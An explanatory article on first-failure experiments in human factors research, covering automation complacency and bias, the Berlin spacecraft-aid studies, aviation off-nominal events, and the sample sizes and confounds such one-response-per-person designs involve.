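# First-failure experiments: measuring a response that each participant can give only once

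## What a first-failure experiment measures

A first-failure experiment measures what people do when automation that has worked correctly for some time fails for the first time. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run such experiments in simulated cockpits, air traffic control and process control. These failures are rare outside the laboratory. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, a set of lecture slides, the psychologist Wickens gives the example of a failure with a rate of 0.1% across all users, which the typical user never encounters. When such a failure does occur, the operator may overlook it. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) cites an airliner crash in the Everglades, before which the crew noticed neither the autopilot disengaging nor the low-altitude alert that followed.

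The first failure is the first error or breakdown of the automation that a participant encounters in an experiment. Any automation failure they encounter after that is a later failure.

### One experiment from start to finish

One example is *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), in which 56 engineering students were in charge of a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. A master alarm then lit up, and the student had to find the cause and send the matching repair order.

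On the first day the students learned to diagnose and manage every possible fault by hand, and all of them passed a test on the procedures. On the second day the experimenters assigned them at random to four groups of 14. One group kept working by hand, and each of the other three received an automated aid that named the cause of every fault. The aids differed in degree of automation, which is how much of the work, from gathering information to acting, is automated. One gave only the diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated one also carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. The aid was always right during practice, but the experimenters told the students that its reliability was high but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before acting on it. They could check by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, each of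 which stayed visible for ten seconds.

The main session had five blocks of 40 minutes. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. In the next three blocks, the aided groups received 18 correct diagnoses, six per block. These were nominal trials, in which everything, including the automation, works as intended. They are meant to give participants a reason to rely on the aid. One more fault occurred at the end of the fourth block, and the aid misdiagnosed it. The computer logged which readings each student opened, when the student sent a repair order, and whether the order was correct. Everyone worked by hand again in the last block.

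Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 sent the wrong repair order that the aid had proposed, a miss rate of 43%. The miss rate is the proportion of failures that participants do not detect within the time allowed. In this experiment, that time ended when the student sent the first repair order. In other experiments, it ends after a fixed number of seconds or when the aircraft lands.

The alarm in this simulation always announced the fault, so the students could overlook only the aid's mistake. In other designs, the automation fails silently. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, gave participants in simulated air traffic control a tool that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The tool missed one conflict, so participants had to notice that something was absent.

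A miss shows that the participant did not catch the failure, but not why. Researchers call the usual reasons complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking automation less than the situation requires because it has been reliable, as when a pilot trusts the autopilot so much that he stops reading the altimeter. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself, as when an operator replaces the valve that the aid has named although the flow reading shows the valve is sound. The two overlap, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as different manifestations of the same attentional problem, present in experts as well as novices.

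The Berlin logs show that only 7 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of 11 who had followed a wrong diagnosis, 6 had not checked everything, 4 had looked at all the right readings but could not report them correctly, and 1 knew of the contradiction but could give no clear reason for ignoring it. So a researcher who treats clicks as evidence of vigilance will mistake some inattentive people for careful ones.

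### Why each participant can give the response only once

An experimenter cannot average ten first failures from each participant, because detecting one failure changes the participant in at least three ways.

Expectancy is how likely the participant thinks a failure is at that moment. An air traffic controller who has heard that a tool is unreliable in the current traffic has a higher expectancy than one who has heard that it is dependable. Bowden and colleagues varied expectancy only through instructions and gave each participant a single failure. Participants detected the failure better when it came during a period of low expected reliability. Since instructions alone can shift detection, seeing an actual failure very probably can too.

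Trust also changes. The second Berlin experiment tested only the most automated aid, with 88 students. Some of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Among the others, trust in the aid rose as it kept working, then fell sharply at the first wrong diagnosis, to slightly below its level after training. Among students who saw the early failure, trust dropped at once and recovered slowly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey estimated in *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper on the same experiment, that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for that one failure.

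Letting the automation run correctly until trust recovers would not reset participants for another first failure, because their checking did not change back along with their trust. Over the rest of the session, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for those who had not, and the gap did not close as trust recovered.

The experimenters had warned every student that the aid could fail, but 18 of 42 still followed the wrong diagnosis. In this field, a "first failure" is therefore the first one a person experiences, even if they already knew that failure was possible. In his slides, Wickens recommends exposing operators to a failure during training so that a failure in real use is not their first.

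### Three comparisons under one name

A miss rate of 43% says little until there is something to set it against, since some faults are hard for everybody. The first-failure effect is the extra misses or delay at a first failure compared with a stated reference condition. In terms of misses:

first-failure effect = miss rate at the first failure − miss rate in the reference condition

Researchers have used three different reference conditions, and the phrase "first-failure effect" covers all of them.

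A first-failure experiment can compare the miss rate at a first failure with the miss rate of people who have already experienced one. Designers and training departments can use the difference to estimate how much operators might gain from experiencing a failure in advance. Manzey and colleagues measured this difference between groups in their second experiment. At the end of the session, 9 of 44 students missed a wrong diagnosis when it was their first, compared with 2 of 44 students who had encountered another at the start.

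The difference in miss rate between people who use automation and people who face the same fault without it bears on whether to install the aid at all, because it shows how much the aid increases errors when it is wrong. In the first Berlin experiment, 18 of 42 aided students got the critical fault wrong, against 1 of 14 who worked by hand. That increase has to be weighed against the aid's benefit when it is right. On the 18 faults before the failure, the aided groups were right about 100% of the time and the manual group 91% of the time, so over all 19 faults the aided students still made fewer wrong diagnoses (about 0.4 each, against about 1.7). Whether the aid is worth installing depends on how much worse the rare error is than the common ones.

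An experiment can compare the miss rate at the first failure after a long run of reliable automation with the rate after a short run. If more participants miss the failure after the long run, the danger grows as the automation goes on working. That would argue for regular drills, and it would mean that short laboratory studies underestimate the danger in the field. There is good reason to expect this result. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, attribute over-reliance to the extended period of proper functioning before the first failure. In an early demonstration of complacency by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, participants were much worse at detecting failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied, but only after about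 20 minutes and only when they also had other tasks to do.

In the second Berlin experiment, however, 6 of 22 students missed a first failure that came after 5 correct diagnoses, and only 3 of 22 missed one that came after 20. The three comparisons, from the same laboratory and the same simulated spacecraft, come out like this:

| Comparison | Miss rate at first failure | Miss rate in the reference condition | Difference |
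|---|---|---|---|
| First against later failure | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) | +16 points |
| Automation against manual control | 18 of 42 (42.9%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | +36 points |
| Long against short reliable run | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | −14 points |

The negative figure comes from only three people. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of run length when they tested it across all four groups, so their result is best read as a failure to detect growing danger, not as evidence that long runs protect people. By contrast, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) found that participants in two of its three task conditions caught the failure more often in the first third of a half-hour session than in the last third. Timing made no difference in the remaining condition. Participants are also more tired and more practised late in such a session,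 which is a separate problem when comparing early and late failures.

The run length also affects the comparison between first and later failures. After 5 correct diagnoses, the students missed 6 of 22 first failures and none of 22 later ones. After 20, they missed 3 first failures and 2 later ones. Nearly all of the 16-point gap comes from the short sessions, and an experimenter who had run only the long ones would have found almost no difference.

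Two comparisons that agree in one experiment, as the first two rows do, may disagree in another. Suppose participants miss 40% of first failures, 10% of later failures, and 40% of the same faults when they work by hand. They miss first failures 30 percentage points more often than later ones, but no more often than they miss the same faults by hand. The fault is hard for anyone who has not seen one like it, and the automation does no harm. A report of a "first-failure effect" in this experiment would be true, but it would not be a good reason to remove the automation.

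### Black swans and gray swans

In a NASA-funded study, Wickens and colleagues examined the same question in aviation and included a wider range of events. They collected simulator experiments with an off-nominal event, meaning an unexpected event in the simulation, such as an automation failure or another aircraft on the runway as the pilot comes in to land. The pilot must notice the other aircraft even if every system on board is working perfectly.

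They divided such events into two kinds, borrowing the names from the writer Nassim Taleb. A black swan is a truly surprising event, such as one on the last landing of a series in which nothing had gone wrong before. A gray swan is merely unexpected, such as the failure of one system late in an experiment in which a different system had failed earlier. They separated the two because people tend to respond slowly to somewhat surprising events but may miss truly surprising ones altogether. In the pooled data, pilots missed 48% of black swans and 29% of gray ones, though that gap came entirely from events outside the cockpit window.

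In practice, Wickens and colleagues counted the first or only off-nominal event in an experiment as black and everything after it as gray. Their contrast resembles the comparison between first and later failures, but its reference condition is looser, because a gray swan can be a quite different kind of event from the one before it. The label also depends on the person as well as the event. The same engine failure is black for a pilot who has never had a system fail in the simulator and gray for one who had a warning light ten minutes ago. Surprise surely also comes in degrees. Bowden and colleagues' participants met only one failure each, so all the failures were black, yet what participants had heard about the tool changed how well they detected the failure.

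### After a missed first failure

Counting events in order works well as long as participants notice them. Suppose a pilot fails to see the aircraft on the runway, lands in the simulator without incident, and meets a second off-nominal event half an hour later. The second event counts as a later one, but the pilot learned nothing from the first. Expectancy, trust and checking are unchanged, so the second event is special in every way the first was. Wickens and colleagues seem to have seen this difficulty. When they discuss whether a first failure differs in kind from those that follow, they set the boundary at the first failure and then add in brackets "or after the pilot realizes that it could occur". For a pilot who missed the first event, these two boundaries fall in different places.

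The choice of which second failures to count as later failures can change the result considerably. In a hypothetical example, 40 participants each meet two failures, and 20 of them miss the first. At the second failure, 2 of the 20 who noticed the first one miss it, as do 10 of the 20 who did not. If every second failure counts as later, the later miss rate is 12 of 40, or 30%, and the first-failure effect is 20 points. If only those who noticed the first failure count, the later miss rate is 10% and the effect is 40 points. The 20-point effect mixes people who have learned that the automation can fail with people who have not. The 40-point effect may partly reflect who was selected, because those who noticed the first failure may have been more watchful from the start and would have missed fewer failures whatever their experience.

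An experiment can avoid this problem by making sure that participants discover the first failure. In the Berlin simulation, a wrong repair order left the alarm red, and the student had to keep the system stable by hand until a correct repair was complete. A student who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the start of the session therefore found out soon afterwards, so the failure at the end was neither the first to occur nor the first the student knew about. If missing a failure has no consequence in the simulation, the experimenter can tell participants what they missed, but they then learn by description what the others learned by experience. If neither is done, a report on later failures needs to give separate miss rates for participants who noticed the first failure and those who did not.

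## How many participants a single observation each requires

In the Berlin experiments, Manzey and colleagues based each miss rate on 14 to 44 students, who gave one response each. A response is either a miss or a detection, so it provides very little information, and the experimenter cannot test the same person again. A more precise estimate therefore requires more participants, and the experimenter can calculate how many before the experiment begins.

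### The precision of one miss rate

Suppose the experimenter scores a miss as 1 and a detection as 0, and the true miss rate is p. A score of 1 turns up with probability p and lies 1 − p from the average. A score of 0 turns up with probability 1 − p and lies p from it. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or simply p(1 − p). Averaging the scores of n people who respond independently divides the variance by n:

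variance of the miss rate = p(1 − p) / n

An observed miss rate p among n participants has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far it typically lies from the true rate. When 18 of the 42 Berlin students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, the standard error was √(0.43 × 0.57 / 42), or about 0.076, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 28% to 58%. Halving that range takes four times as many participants, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n.

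Flight simulator studies often have few participants. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) collected miss rates for off-nominal events by phase of flight. Pilots missed 50% of the events during departure, 47% in cruise, 39% on approach and 20% while taxiing. The departure figure came from one study with eight pilots, which means 4 misses in 8 if each pilot met one event. An exact 95% interval for that result runs from 0.16 to 0.84. This interval contains the rates for the other three phases, so the result doesn't establish that pilots miss the most events during departure. Hooey and colleagues also tell readers to treat the figure with caution.

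### What repeated events are worth

Most experiments in psychology get round this problem by testing each person many times. If each of n people meets k events, the experimenter has nk responses, but responses from one person tend to resemble each other. The correlation between two responses by the same person, written ρ, measures how much. It is 0 when one response gives no hint of the other and 1 when a person always responds the same way. The variance becomes:

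variance of the miss rate = p(1 − p) / (nk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of events per person and ρ is the correlation between events from the same person. In a hypothetical example with ten events per person and a ρ of 0.2, it is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the ten events give as much information as 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6, independent ones. An experiment with one event per person therefore needs about 3.6 times as many people to estimate the miss rate as precisely. At this ρ, even hundreds of events per person would give no more information than 1/ρ = 5 independent ones.

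A ρ of 0.2 is realistic. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which each participant had eight trials where an aid for choosing manoeuvres recommended the worse option. Participants with a more transparent version of the aid followed the bad advice 60.6% of the time (standard error 5.5 percentage points), and the control group did so 51.3% of the time (standard error 6.4). If the 56 participants were divided evenly between the conditions, independent responses would have given standard errors of about 3.3 points. The larger reported errors imply a ρ of roughly 0.26 in the first group and 0.38 in the second, so each participant's eight trials provided as much information as two to three independent ones.

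Repetition also helps when the same person works under both conditions of a comparison, because differences between people then largely cancel out. That is a good part of why a handful of pilots can be enough to compare two displays in routine flying.

None of this is available for first failures, because each participant can have only one. A review of failure-detection research by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a 1977 experiment in which Ephrath and Curry tested four levels of automatic control, three wind conditions, and three failure conditions (a failure in one axis of control, in the other, or in neither). The 15 professional pilots could cover the 36 combinations only by flying several landings each, and a pilot who had noticed one failure knew that there might be more.

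### Chance and stable differences between people

A single response per person also can't show how much the chance of a miss varies between people, however large n is. Suppose two populations of operators both have a miss rate of 50%. In one, every operator has an even chance of missing any given failure. In the other, half the operators always miss and half never do. An experimenter who draws 40 people from either population and shows each of them one failure will see about 20 misses. The results will also vary by the same amount from one experiment to the next, because the variance p(1 − p) depends only on the average rate.

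A second failure under identical conditions would distinguish the two populations. A quarter of the operators in the first population would miss both failures, half would miss one and a quarter would miss neither, whereas nobody in the second would miss exactly one. But conditions are no longer identical once a person has met a failure, so the experimenter can never run this test on first failures. The ρ in the design effect is 0 in the first population and 1 in the second, and the experimenter can't estimate it from one response per person.

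An airline would want to know whether some of its pilots always miss the failure or every pilot sometimes misses it. It could try to identify pilots who always miss and train them separately, but if every pilot sometimes misses, it would do better to change the display or the procedure. Other measurements can help a little to distinguish these cases. If participants who checked the automation least during nominal trials are also the ones who miss the failure, at least part of the difference between people is stable over the session. If the experimenter finds no such link, either case remains possible.

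### Comparing two groups

Most of the interesting questions compare two miss rates, which takes more participants than estimating one. Statistical power is the probability that a study yields a significant result when a true effect of a given size exists. *Statistics Done Wrong* (Reinhart, 2015) uses the example of a coin that may be rigged. A fair coin flipped 100 times lands heads between 40 and 60 times in 95% of runs, and the test's power is the chance that a rigged coin's count falls outside that range. Power increases with a bigger bias or more flips.

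For two separate groups with true miss rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, a standard approximation gives the number of people per group:

n ≈ [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, the usual target. If people miss 50% of first failures and 25% of failures in the reference condition, the first term in the brackets is 1.96 × √0.469 = 1.342, the second is 0.84 × √0.4375 = 0.556, and the square of their sum is 3.60. Dividing by the squared difference between the miss rates, 0.25² = 0.0625, gives 57.6, so the experiment needs 58 people per group, or 116 in all.

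| Miss rates | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (constructed) | 58 |
| 20.5% and 4.5% (Berlin, first and later failures) | 67 |
| 48% and 29% (flight simulators, first and later off-nominal events) | 102 |
| 27.3% and 13.6% (Berlin, after 5 and after 20 correct diagnoses) | 137 |
| 10% and 5% (constructed) | 435 |

These figures are minimums. Fisher's exact test, which is stricter and often used for small counts, raises the requirement from 58 to about 66. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes many more participants.

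The Berlin groups had 44 students for the comparison in the second row and 22 for the one in the fourth. The surprising result, that students missed fewer failures after a longer reliable run, therefore came from groups about a sixth as large as a reliable test of such a difference would need.

Calculating a finished study's power from the difference it observed gives no information beyond the p-value. A study whose result falls exactly on the threshold of significance always appears to have had about 50% power, whatever the true effect. Baguley (2004), in *Understanding statistical power in the context of applied research*, lists such retrospective calculations among the misuses of power.

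### Why a significant result from a small study is too large

With 20 people per group instead of 58, the constructed comparison of 50% and 25% has a power of about 37% by the normal approximation and about 27% with Fisher's exact test. Most such experiments will therefore find no significant difference, although the effect is real and large. A reader who takes the null result as reassurance about the automation will usually be wrong.

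With 20 people per group, the observed miss rates have to differ by about 0.30 to be significant. The true difference is 0.25, so every significant result in the expected direction overstates it. By the normal approximation, the significant results average about 0.40. Fisher's test requires an even larger difference for most outcomes. If 5 of the 20 people in the reference group miss, at least 13 of the 20 in the first-failure group have to miss, a difference of 0.40. With 58 people per group, the threshold drops to 0.18 and the average significant result to about 0.28, close to the true difference.

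The overstatement then makes the next study too small. A second laboratory that puts the reported miss rates of 65% and 25% into the formula will conclude that 24 people per group are enough. If the true rates are 50% and 25%, its study has about 43% power. It will probably fail to replicate the finding, and people may conclude that there was no effect.

Low power also makes it more likely that a significant result is false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons involve a real effect. Tests at the 0.05 level will produce about 45 false positives among the other 900. They will also produce 80 true positives if power is 80%, but only 37 if power is 37%, in which case more than half of the significant results will be false.

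### Eight to ten pilots

Aviation researchers trace this argument to Wickens (2001), who pointed out in *Attention to safety and the psychology of surprise* that accidents are often triggered by surprising, atypical events, while most psychological research on attention deals with typical or average behaviour. Hooey and colleagues cite him for the statistical consequence that simulations often yield one data point per pilot and so support few valid conclusions. In *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues note that even a well-designed simulation may involve only 8 to 10 pilots, which is often enough to study routine performance but too few to infer how pilots respond to off-nominal events.

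With eight pilots in each of two groups, Fisher's exact test gives a significant result only if one group misses at least five more failures than the other, for example 6 of 8 against 1 of 8. If the true miss rates are 50% and 25%, a difference that large occurs in about 9% of experiments. Wickens and Sebok's paper adds that differences in error rate become less reliable as errors become rarer, so it is harder to show that a new design has helped or hurt when operators already catch most failures. Detecting a halved miss rate takes 58 people per group if the original rate is 50%, and 435 if it is 10% (last row of the table).

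Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, had already described the same weakness in a common design that saves the most disruptive event for the last trial. They wrote that researchers often cannot compare conditions with only one data point per participant. They still thought the trial worth running for what experimenters could observe. In one of their taxiing simulations, a display that only the captain could see showed a wrong route, and a first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. Experimenters can learn from very few crews that a failure can cause an argument.

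Wickens (2015), in *Statistical Errors in Aviation Psychology*, argues that conventional tests guard mainly against false positives. When constraints force researchers into low-powered designs, those tests discourage them from reporting real improvements in safety as significant. He advises researchers to weigh the consequences of the decisions that others will base on the results, plan comparisons in advance and report the size of effects that miss the 0.05 level. When Wickens and colleagues pooled their simulator data, they had earlier accepted a level of 0.10 as a trade-off between false positives and false negatives. For the comparison of 50% and 25%, that lowers the requirement from 58 people per group to 46 but doubles the rate of false positives. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false positive about a training drill wastes some simulator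 hours, but a false positive about an alerting system could lead an airline to remove something that works.

### Recent experiments with AI advisers

Experiments on AI advice have used larger samples, and a few come close to the first-failure design. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, before giving a final answer. In the third experiment, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer in the fifth discussion, which was its first error for participants whose chatbot had been right four times and its fifth for those whose chatbot had been wrong every time.

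That experiment had 420 participants in eight cells of 39 to 61 people. If one of the rates is 50%, comparing two cells of 50 can reliably detect a difference of about 27 points, and comparing two halves of the whole sample can detect about 14. The cells are about the size that the constructed example requires and several times larger than a typical group of pilots, but they are still too small to detect modest effects. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues report that participants who received feedback on their answers followed a helpful chatbot 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. With one response per person, detecting a gap that wide takes 18 people per group. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, and detecting that gap takes 384 people per group.

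A study's total sample can also be much larger than the number of people who met a first failure. For their first experiment, Jones and colleagues ran a simulated power analysis, which gave a target of 120 participants. They recruited 140 and kept 123 after excluding those who failed attention checks, answered too fast or admitted to looking things up. The chatbot argued for the right answer in some final discussions and the wrong one in others, and only 24 people had a chatbot that was right four times and then wrong.

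Other studies get more observations by counting several errors per person. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) set a recruitment target of 250 clinicians, based on simulations of the power to detect a 10% drop in diagnostic accuracy. It calculated clinicians' accuracy with the AI from three cases in which the AI had made an inaccurate prediction. With one case per clinician and separate groups, detecting a drop from 75% to 65% would take about 329 people per group. Several cases per person allow a smaller sample, but the second and third errors are not first failures.

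A large number of responses can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI support. In 38 of them (7%), the expert abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. If the assessments were independent, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point. But if, hypothetically, each expert had made 20 assessments and the correlation between assessments by the same expert (ρ) were 0.2, the 560 would carry only as much information as about 117 independent ones, and the standard error would be more than twice as large. After filtering the data, the researchers judged the remaining sample too small for their planned tests and reported only descriptive statistics.

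### Ways to enlarge the sample, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to test more people in the same experiment, but the main obstacle is time. The main session in Berlin lasted 200 minutes and produced one critical response per student. Running 116 people through that session alone would take nearly 390 hours of simulator time. Students are available in such numbers, but airline pilots and process operators seldom are, so a researcher who tests only professionals will usually have to accept a small sample.

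Online recruitment can provide the large samples that single-response experiments need. One study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) analysed 310 people in two conditions, against a target of 300. With one response per person, a sample of 310 split evenly between two groups could detect a difference of about 16 percentage points from a miss rate of 50%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A sample of that size, split the same way, could detect a difference of about 5 points.

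Online participants may behave differently from operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on automation bias and found that five of those that detected it had used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker evidence, and the four that found no bias had also used experts on suitable tasks. Paid online workers gain by finishing quickly, so they may accept a wrong recommendation because they do not care about the answer. If so, a large online sample would give a precise estimate of how these workers respond, rather than how operators do.

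Shorter and simpler tasks also allow more participants per hour. Jones and colleagues limited each discussion to five minutes, so the chatbot gave correct advice for at most 20 minutes before its first error. That may be too short, and the task too simple, to produce the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found after participants had spent about 20 minutes doing several tasks at once.

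Another possibility is to use a graded measure, which carries more information per response than a binary one. Jones and colleagues recorded whether the chatbot had persuaded participants, and also asked how confident they were before and after each discussion. Among the same 84 people, the difference between the chatbot that had always been right and the one that had been right half the time was significant for confidence change (p = 0.026) but not for the yes-or-no measure (p = 0.086). However, a graded measure may be less closely related to the outcome that matters. For example, a change in a pilot's confidence doesn't show whether the pilot avoided hitting another aircraft.

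Researchers also need fewer participants if they test in only one direction. In the study of "I don't know" answers, the researchers hypothesized that AI advice would lower the rate and planned a one-tailed test. A one-tailed test at 0.05 needs 46 people per group, the same as a two-tailed test at 0.10. However, it cannot detect an effect in the opposite direction, and the Berlin comparison of long and short runs suggests that such effects are plausible in this field.

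With sequential testing, the experimenter analyses the data at planned points and stops early if the result is already clear. This suits first-failure experiments because participants usually come to the simulator one at a time. Testing at the halfway point and again at the end, each time at 0.05, raises the rate of false positives from 5% to about 8%, so the experimenter has to use a stricter threshold. One standard rule requires a p-value below 0.029 at both tests. For the comparison of 50% and 25%, this rule raises the maximum from 58 people per group to about 65, but nearly half of the experiments would stop at the halfway point, so the average would be about 50. Experiments that stop early will exaggerate the effect more than the others, with an average observed difference of about 0.35 when the true difference is 0.25.

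Finally, laboratories can share the work. Ten laboratories that each test 12 people with the same protocol will reach the 116 participants that the constructed comparison needs. Each laboratory has to run both conditions, so that differences between simulators, instructors and recruits affect both groups alike. Pooling participants improves the estimate of the overall miss rate less than it improves the comparison, because people tested in one laboratory will resemble each other somewhat, and the design effect applies to them as it does to repeated responses from one person. With a constructed ρ of 0.05 within laboratories, the 120 participants give about as much information about that rate as 77 independent participants would. The laboratories also have to agree on every detail of the protocol in advance, including the one failure that each participant will meet. If that failure is too easy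 or too hard to notice, all ten will have used up their participants.

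## Separating the first failure from practice, fatigue and time on task

The common design that Foyle and Hooey described puts the first failure in the last trial, where it can't affect the other trials. By then the participant has had the most practice, has been working the longest and has seen the automation succeed most often. All three increase together during the session, so a high miss rate at the end doesn't show which of them caused it, or whether the effect of one is masking the effect of another.

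### Which way each influence pushes the miss rate

Time on task is how long the participant has been working when the failure occurs. People who watch for rare signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, a pattern called the vigilance decrement. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports it among participants in a simulated self-driving car who watched for roadway hazards that the automation could not detect. As the drive went on, they spotted fewer hazards and took longer to spot them. Participants can therefore miss a late first failure more often than an early one even if nobody has grown complacent.

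Practice usually reduces misses. In the first Berlin experiment, the students who worked by hand throughout diagnosed 87% of faults correctly in the first 40 minutes and averaged 91% over the next two hours. Practised participants also have more attention to spare for anything odd. Practice can therefore hide a rise in misses caused by a long reliable run.

Practice can look like complacency. Over the blocks, the aided students opened fewer of the readings that could help them check a diagnosis, but they still opened about 93.5% of the readings they strictly needed. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the students had learned which readings were essential. An experimenter who counted every click would have reported falling vigilance, although much of the decline came from more efficient checking.

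Comparing first with later failures introduces another kind of practice. A participant who has already experienced a failure knows that the automation can fail, but has also practised spotting which readings disagree, taking over and correcting the problem. This practice lowers the miss rate at later failures and so enlarges the first-failure effect, even if the participant is no more suspicious than before. Fatigue has the opposite effect, because participants are more tired by the time of a later failure.

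| What changes during the session | Effect on a late first failure, compared with an early one | Effect on the first-failure effect, compared with later failures |
|---|---|---|
| More time on task | More misses, which look like growing complacency | Shrinks it, because later failures find people more tired |
| More practice at the task | Fewer misses, which can hide growing complacency | Enlarges it |
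| Practice at handling failures | None, because nobody has met one | Enlarges it |
| Length of the reliable run | Probably more misses (this is usually the question) | Enlarges it if the run before the later failure is shorter |

Influences such as fatigue and practice can cancel each other out. If fatigue raises the miss rate at later failures by 10 percentage points and practice at handling failures lowers it by 10 (constructed figures), the experimenter measures the right effect size by luck, and a laboratory that runs longer sessions will get a different result.

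### One failure, early or late

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman gave each participant one automation failure in a 30-minute session and compared failures in the first 10 minutes with failures in the last 10. One group tracked, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time in a complex flight simulation. A second group used the same simulation but only monitored the engines. A third group did a simple visual vigilance task.

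No participant experienced a second failure, so a difference between early and late failures cannot be due to practice at handling failures or to knowing that the automation had already failed. The design also separates time from workload, because two groups watched the same kind of display for the same half hour and only one of them had other work to do.

The groups given the full simulation and the simple vigilance task caught the early failure more often than the late one, while the group that only monitored the simulation did equally well at both times. The decline in the simple task looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement, which is a reason not to read the decline in the full simulation as complacency. The monitoring-only group had worked just as long and had seen the automation run correctly for just as long, but with no other task, twenty more minutes of both did not visibly increase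 its misses. This lack of difference is weak evidence, though, because each person gave only one response. By the formula in the previous section, an experiment needs 93 people at each failure time to reliably detect a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 50%.

The design confounds the length of the reliable run with time on task. A participant whose failure came in the 25th minute had both worked for 25 minutes and seen 25 minutes of correct automation. The participants with three tasks may have missed more late failures because they were tired, or because they had learned that they could safely give the engines less attention than their other tasks.

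Molloy and Parasuraman found that participants in the full simulation detected the single automation failure less well than others detected engine malfunctions under manual control. This shows that automation impaired detection, but determining whether the impairment grows during the session requires separate manual miss rates for early and late malfunctions.

### Spreading the experience over several sessions

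Fatigue builds up within a session and fades between sessions, while experience with the automation carries over. An experimenter can therefore separate their effects by spreading the reliable run over several sessions. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) reported two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They also assessed whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two studies and places the single-failure test in the second.

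Monitoring got worse as participants gained experience with the system. It was also worse on displays that were more demanding to monitor, and it kept declining with experience on those displays. Trust rose with the automation's reliability, and the more participants trusted the automation, the worse they monitored.

A decline from one session to the next is better evidence for complacency than a decline within one half-hour. If people have time to recover between sessions, fatigue can't easily explain the drop. Practice at flying should work against a decline, because participants who fly more easily have more attention left for the displays. If participants meet a failure in more than one session, the earlier failure should make them more watchful, so the decline would understate the effect of a long trouble-free run.

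Boredom can still carry over, because a person doing the same task for the third time may be fully rested but no longer interested. The relation between trust and monitoring doesn't rule out boredom either, because both changed with reliability, and people who were losing interest might report high trust because nothing had gone wrong. Still, the result is in the opposite direction from that of the second Berlin experiment, where students missed fewer first failures after the longer run.

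### What the Berlin design controls

Manzey and colleagues gave two of the four groups in that experiment an extra failure at the start of the session, so the failure at the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, was their second.

For a given session length, the failure at the end came at the same time whether it was a student's first or second. The two groups were equally tired and had practised the task almost equally, so neither fatigue nor practice can explain the 16-point gap in their miss rates. In a simpler design, where each participant meets one failure halfway through and another at the end, fatigue and practice would also have affected that gap.

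An early failure shows participants that the aid can be wrong, but it also gives them practice at recovering, so the two effects are still confounded. The practice probably mattered little here. Reichenbach and colleagues report that the students had already learned to manage seven kinds of fault by hand and had to pass a 45-minute test trial the day before, so they had less left to learn about recovery. The early failure also changed how many of the necessary readings the students opened, a step that comes before any recovery. To separate the two effects completely, an experimenter could add a group that rehearses the recovery by hand without ever seeing the aid make a mistake.

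The comparison of short and long runs is harder to interpret, because students who saw more correct diagnoses also spent longer at the console. They met about five faults in each 30-minute block, so 5 correct diagnoses took half an hour and 20 took two hours. Practice over those two hours may have hidden some growth in complacency.

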